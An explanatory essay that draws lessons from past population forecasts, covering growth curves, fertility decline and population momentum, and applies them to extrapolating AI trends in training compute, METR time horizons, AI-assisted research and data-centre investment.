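# What failed population forecasts teach about extrapolating AI trends

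## How growth trends are extrapolated, for people and for AI

Population forecasters and AI forecasters both use past measurements to work out how fast something has been growing, then extend that growth into the future. Demographers, who study the size and make-up of populations, were already publishing such forecasts before the Second World War, so most of their older forecasts can now be compared with what happened. AI forecasts are newer, and many are for dates still to come, so AI forecasters may be able to learn from the population forecasts that went wrong.

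The best-known failures date from the 1960s, when world population was growing by about 2% a year. *Population and the Environment* (Harris, Roach and Codur, 2025) describes how writers such as Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned that runaway growth could cancel all the benefits of science and economic growth, much as Thomas Malthus had predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. Under an equation from 1960, population would even become infinite in November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people, a number that now rises by less than 1% a year.

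It is tempting to conclude that the population experts extended an exponential curve and landed far too high. Most of that is wrong. Paul Ehrlich was a biologist, and the 1960 equation came out of an electrical engineering department. Demographers' own totals for the whole world were often close. In 2000 a panel of the US National Research Council judged the world projections then in use, which ran to 2050, to be plausible and scientifically sound, as PRB (2001), the Population Reference Bureau, reported. (That was a verdict on the method, and the panel trusted projections for single countries, or for later dates, rather less.)

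Some of demographers' worst forecasts were also too low. Keyfitz's *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984) describes the embarrassment of official agencies in the mid-1940s, when the birth rate unexpectedly began to rise and their forecasts fell visibly short. More recently, long-range projections have been too high. Harris and colleagues note that the United Nations has repeatedly lowered its own projections as growth has slowed since the 1990s.

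### Three shapes of growth

Whether a trend can last depends heavily on its percentage growth rate and on how that rate changes with size. The rate can stay the same, fall or rise as size increases, and each case has a standard formula. In the three formulas below, N₀ is the starting size and N(t) is the size after t years.

Under exponential growth the percentage rate r never changes:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

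The doubling time is therefore constant too. It equals ln 2 / r, which for slow growth is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. At 2% a year, a population doubles in about 35 years. Harris and colleagues calculate that 5 billion people growing at that rate would become 20 billion after 70 years and 40 billion in a little over a century.

Under S-shaped growth, which mathematicians call logistic, the percentage rate falls as size rises and reaches zero at a ceiling K:

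N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−st))

Here s is the growth rate when the quantity N is tiny compared with the ceiling K, and the actual growth rate at any moment is s × (1 − N/K). The yearly additions grow until N reaches half of K, which is called the inflection point, and then shrink.

Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. In the simplest version it rises in direct proportion, so that twice the size means twice the rate:

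N(t) = N₀ / (1 − t/T)

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 25 years, the next takes twelve and a half and the one after that about six, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 50 years. The formula's value grows without limit as the date T approaches, and at T the formula divides by zero. No real quantity can grow without limit in a finite time, so even a hyperbolic curve that fits past data well must stop fitting before T. The usual reason for expecting such a curve is feedback, in which a larger quantity speeds up its own growth.

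In the next table, all three curves start at 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 50.

| Year | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 167 |
| 40 | 223 | 213 | 500 |
| 49 | 266 | 248 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | no value |
| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | no value |

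After ten years the three curves are so close that a census with an error of a few per cent could not distinguish them. The exponential and the S-curve stay within 5% of each other for four decades and then diverge widely, which makes it hard to find a ceiling from early data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it does not fit an S-curve to its own series partly because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

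The percentage growth rate gives an earlier clue to the curve's shape than the total does. By year 10 in the table, the hyperbola's rate has risen to 2.5% a year and the S-curve's has slipped to 1.95%, while the exponential's is still 2%. Yearly additions can mislead because they can keep rising well after the percentage rate has begun to fall. According to figures that Harris and colleagues collected, world population growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s, but the average yearly addition rose from about 66 million people to about 85 million.

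### Four AI trends

Forecasters of AI extend several series, and four of them come up again and again.

The AI trend with the firmest numbers is growth in computing power, or *compute*, the field's shorthand for processors and the calculations they perform. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute (the number of calculations used to train one leading language model) grows by a factor of five each year, doubling every 5.2 months. The supply of new chips grows more slowly. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

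Training data is the text and other material a model learns from. Developers count it in *tokens*, the units of text a language model reads, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The datasets used to train large language models double in size about every eight months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as summarised in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The stock of good human-written text is finite, and Epoch AI estimates it at around 300 trillion tokens, according to Longterm Wiki.

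*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same ones. They then estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's time, and the model is usually several times faster. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the long run.

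AI's contribution to AI research is the newest of the four series and the hardest to measure. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused more than half of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The trend matters for the shape of the curve because it is a feedback loop in which better models do more research that produces better models. Davidson (2026),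 in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps and concludes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken it.

All four change much faster than population. World population rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8.2 billion in 2025, fewer than two doublings in 75 years. At Epoch AI's rate, training compute doubles about fourteen times in six years. Keyfitz thought that population over the next five years hardly needed forecasting, because demographers essentially already know it. Over five years at the present rate, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3,000. It is therefore safer to ask how many further doublings a forecast assumes than how many years it covers.

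### Projections and forecasts

A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen. The United Nations figures for 2100 depend heavily on the number of children each woman is assumed to have. The medium version, which Harris and colleagues set out, gives a world population of about 10.2 billion. Adding half a child per woman raises it to over 14 billion, and subtracting half a child lowers it to about 7 billion. All three figures are correct as projections. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in their *Introduction* to a volume on population forecasting, point out that a projection can only be wrong if someone has made a mistake in the calculation. A forecast can also be wrong because the birth rate turned out differently than expected.

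By Keyfitz's account, statistical agencies adopted this distinction to protect their reputations. Before the 1940s, P.K. Whelpton, who pioneered the method, simply called such figures estimates. Then births rose and the estimates proved wrong. The agencies could not stop publishing, because demand was strong, but they did not want the public to start doubting their censuses as well. So they began to describe their figures for future years as the results of stated assumptions, which shielded them from blame. Users still treated the figures as forecasts. They reasoned that an official body would hardly publish numbers it thought useless, and they usually accepted the assumptions without examining them. Keyfitz calls the arrangement a fiction, but a useful one, because it protected the agency while giving the public a forecast.

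Ahlburg and Lutz argue that an agency's middle projection is a forecast, whatever the agency calls it. They reason that an agency could compute any number of projections but publishes only a few, so it must have chosen the middle one because it thought that outcome the most likely. This seems right for the central figure in an official series, but not for every projection. Harris and colleagues carry 2% growth forward to 40 billion people to show that the growth cannot continue, so their figure is not a failed prediction. The United Nations has moved towards plain forecasting. It now publishes a range that it gives a 95% chance of containing the true population, which is a claim about what will happen.

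AI trends invite the same confusion, often without anyone publishing a projection. Keyfitz observed that a growth rate or a doubling time is an implicit projection, because it encourages readers to suppose the rate will continue, while letting the author deny having said so. "Doubling every seven months" strictly describes only the past. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend that doubling to 2030 and arrive at AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", OpenAI's model of 2023. They caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but the number is much easier to remember than the caution. The series behind it also measures the length of test tasks, which is much narrower than capability.

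Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this step from test tasks to ordinary work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research, Naam calculates that the task lengths inferred from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times what OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times what Google saw. The OpenAI figure also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, though four months is a short period. If Naam is right, METR's measurements of its own tasks could still be accurate, but they would not be a reliable forecast about jobs.

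Forecasters can state a trend projection separately from their own judgement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Projecting the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had recently picked up and so forecast 24 hours, with a range from about 15 to 40. Seven weeks later a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too low. That estimate was rough, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not by itself settle whether the forecast was too low. Still, because the projection and the adjustment were stated separately, readers can tell which of them was responsible for an error.

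Seven weeks is also a very short wait. Keyfitz reckoned that a population forecaster must wait 20 or 30 years, most of a career, to find out how a forecast did, and that this delay makes long-range forecasting less responsible. Forecasters of AI benchmarks can correct themselves within months, but they can't do so on larger questions, such as when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, looked at predictions of that date and found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating new ones. They advise governments to use such predictions as planners use scenarios, and to decide beforehand which observable events, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, should make them revise their assumptions.

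## Falling birth rates and the end of rapid population growth

The world population growth rate peaked in 1963. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the United Nations' yearly figures, gives a rate of 2.28% for that year and 0.83% for 2026, or about 69 million more people in 2026.

The peak is sharp partly because famine in China had reduced world growth to 1.6% in 1960, and births surged when it ended. The World Bank's series, in FRED's *Population Growth for World*, also peaks in 1963, but at only 2.12%, and it barely changes over the next eight years. An analyst with those figures in 1971 would have seen almost perfect exponential growth at about 2.1% a year, with no sign that it was about to end.

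The decline was also uneven. In the UN figures, annual growth slowed to 1.74% in 1978 and then rose to 1.84% by 1987, partly because the large generation born in the 1960s was having children. The number of people added each year peaked in 1990, at almost 94 million, 27 years after the percentage growth rate peaked.

### The demographic transition

According to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), demographers had predicted the slowdown. They based their prediction on the *demographic transition*, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Until about 1700, women had many children, but so many of the children died that world population grew by only 0.04% a year, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years. Then health improved and death rates fell. Birth rates usually stayed high for decades afterwards, so populations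 grew quickly. Growth slowed once birth rates fell too.

Demographers measure births with the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the current rate for each age. Because it reflects a single year, the rate drops for a while if many women put off having children, even if they all end up with as many as their mothers had. *Replacement level* is the fertility at which each generation replaces itself. It is about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low. Harris and colleagues estimate that it is about 2.2 in developing countries, where more girls and young women die before or during their childbearing years.

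The world's total fertility rate was over 5 in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. Fertility fell much faster in some countries. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960, but the rate fell below replacement in the early 1980s and reached a low of 0.72 in 2023. China's rate fell from about six in the late 1960s to under three by the end of the 1970s, before the one-child rule, and is now about one. Africa's decline started later, and Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports a fall from almost 7 in the 1970s to almost 4.

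### From children per woman to growth per year

A short formula connects fertility to growth. Let R be the number of daughters per woman who survive to the age of motherhood, and T the length of a generation, roughly 28 years. Each generation is then R times as large as the one before, so over T years the population multiplies by R. The yearly growth rate r that produces this satisfies e^(rT) = R, which gives:

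r = ln(R) / T

R is the total fertility rate multiplied by the share of babies who are girls, about 0.488, and by the share of girls who survive to motherhood. With five children per woman and 85% survival, R is 5 × 0.488 × 0.85, or about 2.07. The natural logarithm of 2.07 is 0.73, and dividing that by 28 gives 0.026, or growth of 2.6% a year.

| Children per woman | Girls who survive to motherhood | Surviving daughters per woman | Long-run growth per year |
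|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 34% | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 6.0 | 85% | 2.49 | 3.3% |
| 5.0 | 85% | 2.07 | 2.6% |
| 3.3 | 90% | 1.45 | 1.3% |
| 2.1 | 98% | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 1.8 | 99% | 0.87 | −0.5% |
| 1.3 | 99% | 0.63 | −1.7% |

The table reproduces the whole transition. At six children per woman, a population can stay the same size or grow by over 3% a year, depending on how many girls survive. Once most girls survive, growth depends almost entirely on fertility. Because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of fertility, halving fertility always lowers the growth rate by about 2.5 percentage points, whether the fall is from six children to three or from three to one and a half.

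In the formula, population growth reaches zero at 2.1 children per woman and keeps falling if fertility drops further. A population with 1.8 children per woman would eventually halve about every 140 years, and one with 1.3 about every 42 years.

These are long-run rates, which a population reaches only after fertility and mortality have held steady for several generations. For the world today, 2.3 children per woman and an assumed 95% survival give growth of about 0.2% a year, a quarter of the actual rate.

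### Population momentum

Most of the difference is *population momentum*, growth that continues after fertility falls because many people are still young. Harris and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary country, Equatoria, where each generation has been twice as large as the last. Of its 7 million people, 4 million are under 25, 2 million are aged 25 to 50 and 1 million are over 50.

Suppose fertility in Equatoria drops to replacement level overnight. Over the next 25 years, the 4 million young people grow up and have 4 million children, while the 2 million adults move into the oldest group. The total is now 4 + 4 + 2, or 10 million. After another 25 years it is 4 + 4 + 4, or 12 million, where it stays. The population has grown by 71% since fertility fell to replacement level. If fertility took a generation to fall, which is more realistic, the population would grow for 75 years and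 more than double.

Similarly, India's fertility is already below replacement, but Down To Earth's *World population day* reports that its population will keep growing until the mid-2060s. For the world as a whole, the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth expected by 2054, to today's young age structure. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to around 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, so the number of births can hold steady for a time even as each woman has fewer children.

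Population momentum also prolongs decline. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* puts Thailand's fertility at about 0.8 children per woman. At that rate, each generation of women is about 39% as large as the one before, and there would be about 6 great-granddaughters for every 100 of today's young women. Even if fertility then quickly returned to replacement level, the population would keep shrinking for decades because there would be so few mothers.

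Total population is a very late indicator of falling birth rates. World population has more than doubled since the 1960s, even though fertility has more than halved.

### Why parents have fewer children

Rapid growth ended because births fell. If a physical limit such as a food shortage had ended it, we would expect death rates to have risen. Instead, life expectancy kept rising and reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995. Government pressure explains part of the fall in births, especially in China, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that never limited family size. Knowing exactly how many people the Earth could feed would have done little to help an analyst in 1965 predict when growth would slow.

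It is less clear why parents came to want fewer children. One old explanation is that more children survived. Parents need an average of six births to have two surviving children if only a third reach adulthood, but little more than two if 95% do. The timing fits in most countries, since death rates usually fell well before birth rates. But French birth rates began falling in the late eighteenth century, when a great many children still died young. Better survival also can't explain why so many couples now stop at one child or have none.

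Women's schooling is another possible cause of falling birth rates. Women who stay in education tend to marry and have their first child later, and they give up more income if they leave work. For most of the twentieth century, better-educated women had smaller families, and the United Nations still recommends education and later marriage as ways to reduce high fertility. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, found that the recent fall has come mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Schooling may well have started the decline in many places without sustaining it.

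Economists have tended to stress cost. In Gary Becker's standard model, parents choose both how many children to have and how much to spend on each. When good jobs require long schooling, each child costs more, and parents have fewer. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, start from Becker's model but think that a change in what adults want from life explains more of the recent fall in rich countries than current costs and policies do. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that higher house prices, often blamed for falling births, could raise or lower them overall, because they make renters poorer but owners richer.

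Contraception clearly helps people have the number of children they want, but it's less clear that it changes that number. Birth rates fell across Europe and North America long before the pill, then rose for a while during the baby boom, when couples already knew how to avoid having children.

The remaining explanation is norms, meaning what people regard as a normal family. In nineteenth-century Europe, provinces that shared a language often began having smaller families at about the same time, even where their incomes differed, which suggests that people were copying one another. Kearney and Levine describe the modern version as "shifting priorities", in which work, leisure and a more demanding idea of good parenting have made parenthood less central to adult life. They compare successive generations of women and find more childlessness and fewer children over their lifetimes, so postponement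 alone can't explain the decline. However, researchers often have to infer norms from the behaviour they want to explain, which weakens the explanation.

To separate worldwide causes of fertility change from local ones, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to the fertility of 236 countries and territories since 1950. The model splits each series into a component shared by all of them and a trend of its own. The shared component peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the separate trends, of which 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. They conclude that none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern, and say they are left with preferences and norms "more by elimination than by conviction".

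They then suggest, in what they call a more speculative conjecture, that modernity itself is the cause. In a society of large organisations and formal credentials, people give up a lot to have a third child and lose little by having none. Women's role outside the home has also changed more than men's role inside it. Modernity would reach different countries at different times, which might be why it appears in the model as hundreds of separate trends. But such a broad cause is very hard to test, because almost every country has been getting more modern for as long as there have been good records.

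They add that children come in whole numbers, so it takes very little to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. This slightly overstates the point, since half of all women would need to have one child fewer, though the change for each of them is small. At 1.3, the table above shows that the population would shrink more than three times as fast as at 1.8.

Different causes probably dominated at different stages. Child survival, schooling and contraception fit the long fall from six children per woman to about two. They explain much less of a fall from two to one. The best candidates for that are costs and norms, which are also the hardest to forecast.

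### How far fertility will fall

The theory of the demographic transition correctly predicted that birth rates would fall, but it was much vaguer about where they would stop. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026) recount in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* that demographers assumed for decades that one region after another would settle at a little over two births per woman, the replacement level at which population would level off. But couples don't consider replacement level when they decide whether to have a child. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1.

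According to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*, more than two-thirds of people already live in countries with birth rates below replacement. The dispute now is over whether forecasters were wrong to expect births to stop falling at a comfortable level, which would be the opposite of the error people made in the 1960s.

As of October 2026, the current official projection is the UN's 2024 revision, which has world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its main projection, world fertility falls gradually to 2.1 births per woman around 2050, and Africa's approaches 2 by the end of the century.

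Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's August 2026 paper is much more pessimistic about births. Its model has population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde's later essay, *The Luxury of Children* (2026), puts the peak at around 2055. Other groups' projections fall in between. Harris and colleagues cite one from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis of 9.7 billion around 2070, and MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* reports an older one from the University of Washington that put the peak at about 2064.

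Part of the dispute is about current fertility. Many countries don't register all their births, so nobody knows this year's world fertility to the nearest tenth of a child, and a tenth is enough to matter. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already, while the UN doesn't expect this until about the middle of the century. Fernández-Villaverde has dated the crossing to 2023 in an interview and to 2025 in the essay, which suggests that it can't be dated precisely.

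Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound in fertility as women who postponed children have them. They guess that fertility will be about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, with only very religious societies holding at 1.8. They admit that they don't know whether fertility will recover, and that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could change the outcome. They are right to be cautious, because assuming that low fertility will last is also an extrapolation, and forecasters who made the same assumption before the baby boom were wrong. Our World in Data suggests that fertility falls as countries develop and then rises again at high levels of development, though perhaps not to two children per woman.

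World population can peak at 9 billion only if fertility averages well below replacement across the whole world, Africa included, for the next three decades, or if there are already fewer people than the UN estimates. Even if fertility went to replacement level now and stayed there, population momentum would carry the world to roughly 9.5 billion by the mid-2050s. The UN expects Africa to grow from 1.5 billion people to 3.8 billion by 2100, an increase larger than the net increase it projects for the whole world. If African fertility falls as fast as Latin America's or East Asia's did, the UN's projected peak is much too high.

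The two forecasts should be easy to tell apart well before 2056. Growing from 8.3 billion people today to 9 billion by then would mean adding only about 23 million a year on average, while the UN projects about 53 million. Even if annual growth fell in a straight line from today's 69 million to zero in 2056, the population would still reach 9.3 billion. So if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, and the UN's estimate of today's population is accurate, births will have to drop steeply within the next ten years or so.

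## Investment in AI computing power and what could slow it

Growth in AI computing power depends on far fewer decisions than population growth, which slowed because hundreds of millions of couples chose to have fewer children. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. Much of this capital expenditure, or capex, now pays for AI data centres.

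### What has already slowed

"Compute growth" can refer to several quantities, and only some of them have slowed.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | about 5× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 6× | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Installed stock of AI computing power | 3.3× | average since 2022 |
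| Installed stock of AI computing power | 2.6× | latest year |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | latest year |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. But leading companies now publish little about how they train their models, and Epoch AI has limited data after early 2025. Its estimate therefore mostly covers the first half of the decade, and outsiders can't tell whether compute is still growing at that rate.

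Growth in chip sales has clearly slowed. Epoch AI links the sixfold growth of 2023 to the rush for Nvidia's H100 chip after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between products, since by July Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips. The surge of 2023 is also a poor baseline. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 2.5-fold a year. Growth in sales may have returned to an older trend after one exceptional year, much as part of the fall in population growth after 1963 was the end of a rebound from famine.

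The installed stock of chips follows sales with a delay because it includes chips from earlier years. It roughly tripled in 2025, and its growth has since slowed towards that of sales. Capacity to run models has grown faster than either. Running an AI agent depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as on raw calculation, and Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* accounts for all three.

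These rates can't all continue. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs almost doubles each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow only slightly faster than the world total.

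### Who pays

Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%.

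That simple extrapolation did well, though if anything it predicted the crossing too late. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in, according to Fitzgerald, although the trends had put Alphabet's crossing in early 2027 and Meta's in the second half of that year. A European Commission fine and a large inventory bill added to Alphabet's shortfall, so this one quarter is weak evidence. Over the past twelve months, the four companies' free cash flow, meaning the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% to $62 billion.

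All of these companies are still profitable, because they deduct the cost of a data centre from profits gradually over its working life, even though they pay the cash upfront. They can keep building after their spending exceeds the cash they bring in, but they will need more outside funding. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

Shareholders have become harder to please. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October, the worst in the company's history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that investors were also worried about slowing growth in Google's search business, so concern about AI spending doesn't fully explain the fall. Microsoft's shares rose that week.

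Lenders seem more willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. About $34.5 billion is for chips. Investors lend to a separate company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5% and ranks below it for repayment.

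Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs, which seems right for the next year or two. Broadcom's guarantees are less reassuring in a general downturn. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as Broadcom's own sales and the resale value of the chips were falling.

Whether this debt is safe depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue about eightyfold in a year, a pace Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable.

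Strategists at Goldman Sachs estimate that the five big American cloud companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their spending, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice, since the labs pay much of their revenue to the cloud companies as rent. Unless many other customers pay for AI, the labs would have to keep growing fast for several more years for the cloud companies to break even.

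### Chips, electricity and construction

For now, shortages limit growth more than reluctance to spend does. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% in the year, according to Epoch AI.

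An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and joining them requires a difficult step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and packaging, not processors, held back production in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of the growth in spending therefore pays for more expensive parts. But production can also rise quickly. Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly by moving to a more powerful design.

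Electricity is harder to expand quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that each year the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold and their power needs doubled, so efficiency gains offset only a small part of the growth. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

If AI's total electricity demand also doubled every year, after four years it would be about sixteen times what New York state uses now. Computing power would grow more slowly unless power companies connected all of that supply on time or chips became energy-efficient far faster than they have so far.

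A site that already has a large grid connection and permits is therefore very valuable. Anthropic's data centre programme uses five such sites with several developers, so that work can proceed at all of them at once.

The effect of construction time is clearest at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips by June 2025. At that rate, the record should double again by early next year. But Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expects no site to be clearly larger than the present leader, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, before the second half of 2027. The pause affects only the largest site, and companies can keep adding others, though some of those are also years away. Meta has agreed to lease two data centre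 projects in Texas and Louisiana that will cost $41 billion to build, under leases that begin in 2028 and 2029.

### How long spending can keep growing

Even with plenty of chips and power, spending can't grow much faster than the economy for long. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, to make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Epoch AI's figures imply that the US economy is worth about $33 trillion a year. If spending multiplies by g each year, and the economy stays the same size, the time until spending equals the whole economy is:

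t = ln(33 / 0.957) / ln(g)

At 2.5-fold growth, t is 3.54 / 0.916, or 3.9 years. The next table repeats the calculation for slower growth and for a tenth of the economy.

| Growth in spending per year | Reaches 10% of the US economy | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (recent growth in chip computing power) | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.06× (TrendForce, 2026) | 1.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.7× (trend since 2023) | 2.3 years | 6.7 years |
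| 1.6× (TrendForce, forecast for 2027) | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |

The starting figure hardly matters, because at 2.5-fold annual growth, halving it would delay the crossing by only nine months. Not all of this spending is on AI or in the United States, and the economy will grow in the meantime, but correcting for these would add a year or two at most to the date. Companies can't buy more than the world produces, and investors would probably balk long before spending reached 10% of the economy. The rapid percentage growth in spending must therefore end soon, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

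Computing power has no such limit in the near term. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a fixed budget buys more every year. Last year's chips also keep working; Google, for example, expects its servers to last six years.

Suppose that spending stopped growing today after a long period in which chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year. The installed stock would then equal about 13 months of sales at the current rate. With flat spending and chips that improve by 30% a year, the stock would double in the first year, grow by two thirds in the second and by half in the third. After five years it would be about ten times as large as today. Had sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about a hundred times as large. (Both figures ignore worn-out chips, which would make little difference, since today's stock would be a small part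 of the total.)

Besides hardware, a model's abilities depend on training methods and on how cheaply software can run it. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient in the next year. A fixed budget would still slow progress, because researchers would have less new computing power for training and experiments than they were counting on. But Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if the labs' computing power grows more slowly.

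### How far the comparison with birth rates holds

Population growth and AI investment both depend on people weighing costs against returns. Parents had fewer children as schooling became longer and more expensive, even though there was no food shortage. Companies likewise build fewer data centres if they expect to earn less from them. AI investment could therefore slow because investors lost interest, even if there were still electricity to spare.

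Both trends also have momentum. The stock of chips would keep growing after investment fell, just as a young population keeps growing after fertility falls. On the assumptions above, if companies halved their spending overnight, the installed stock would still grow by about half in the next year. Contracts add to this momentum. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun.

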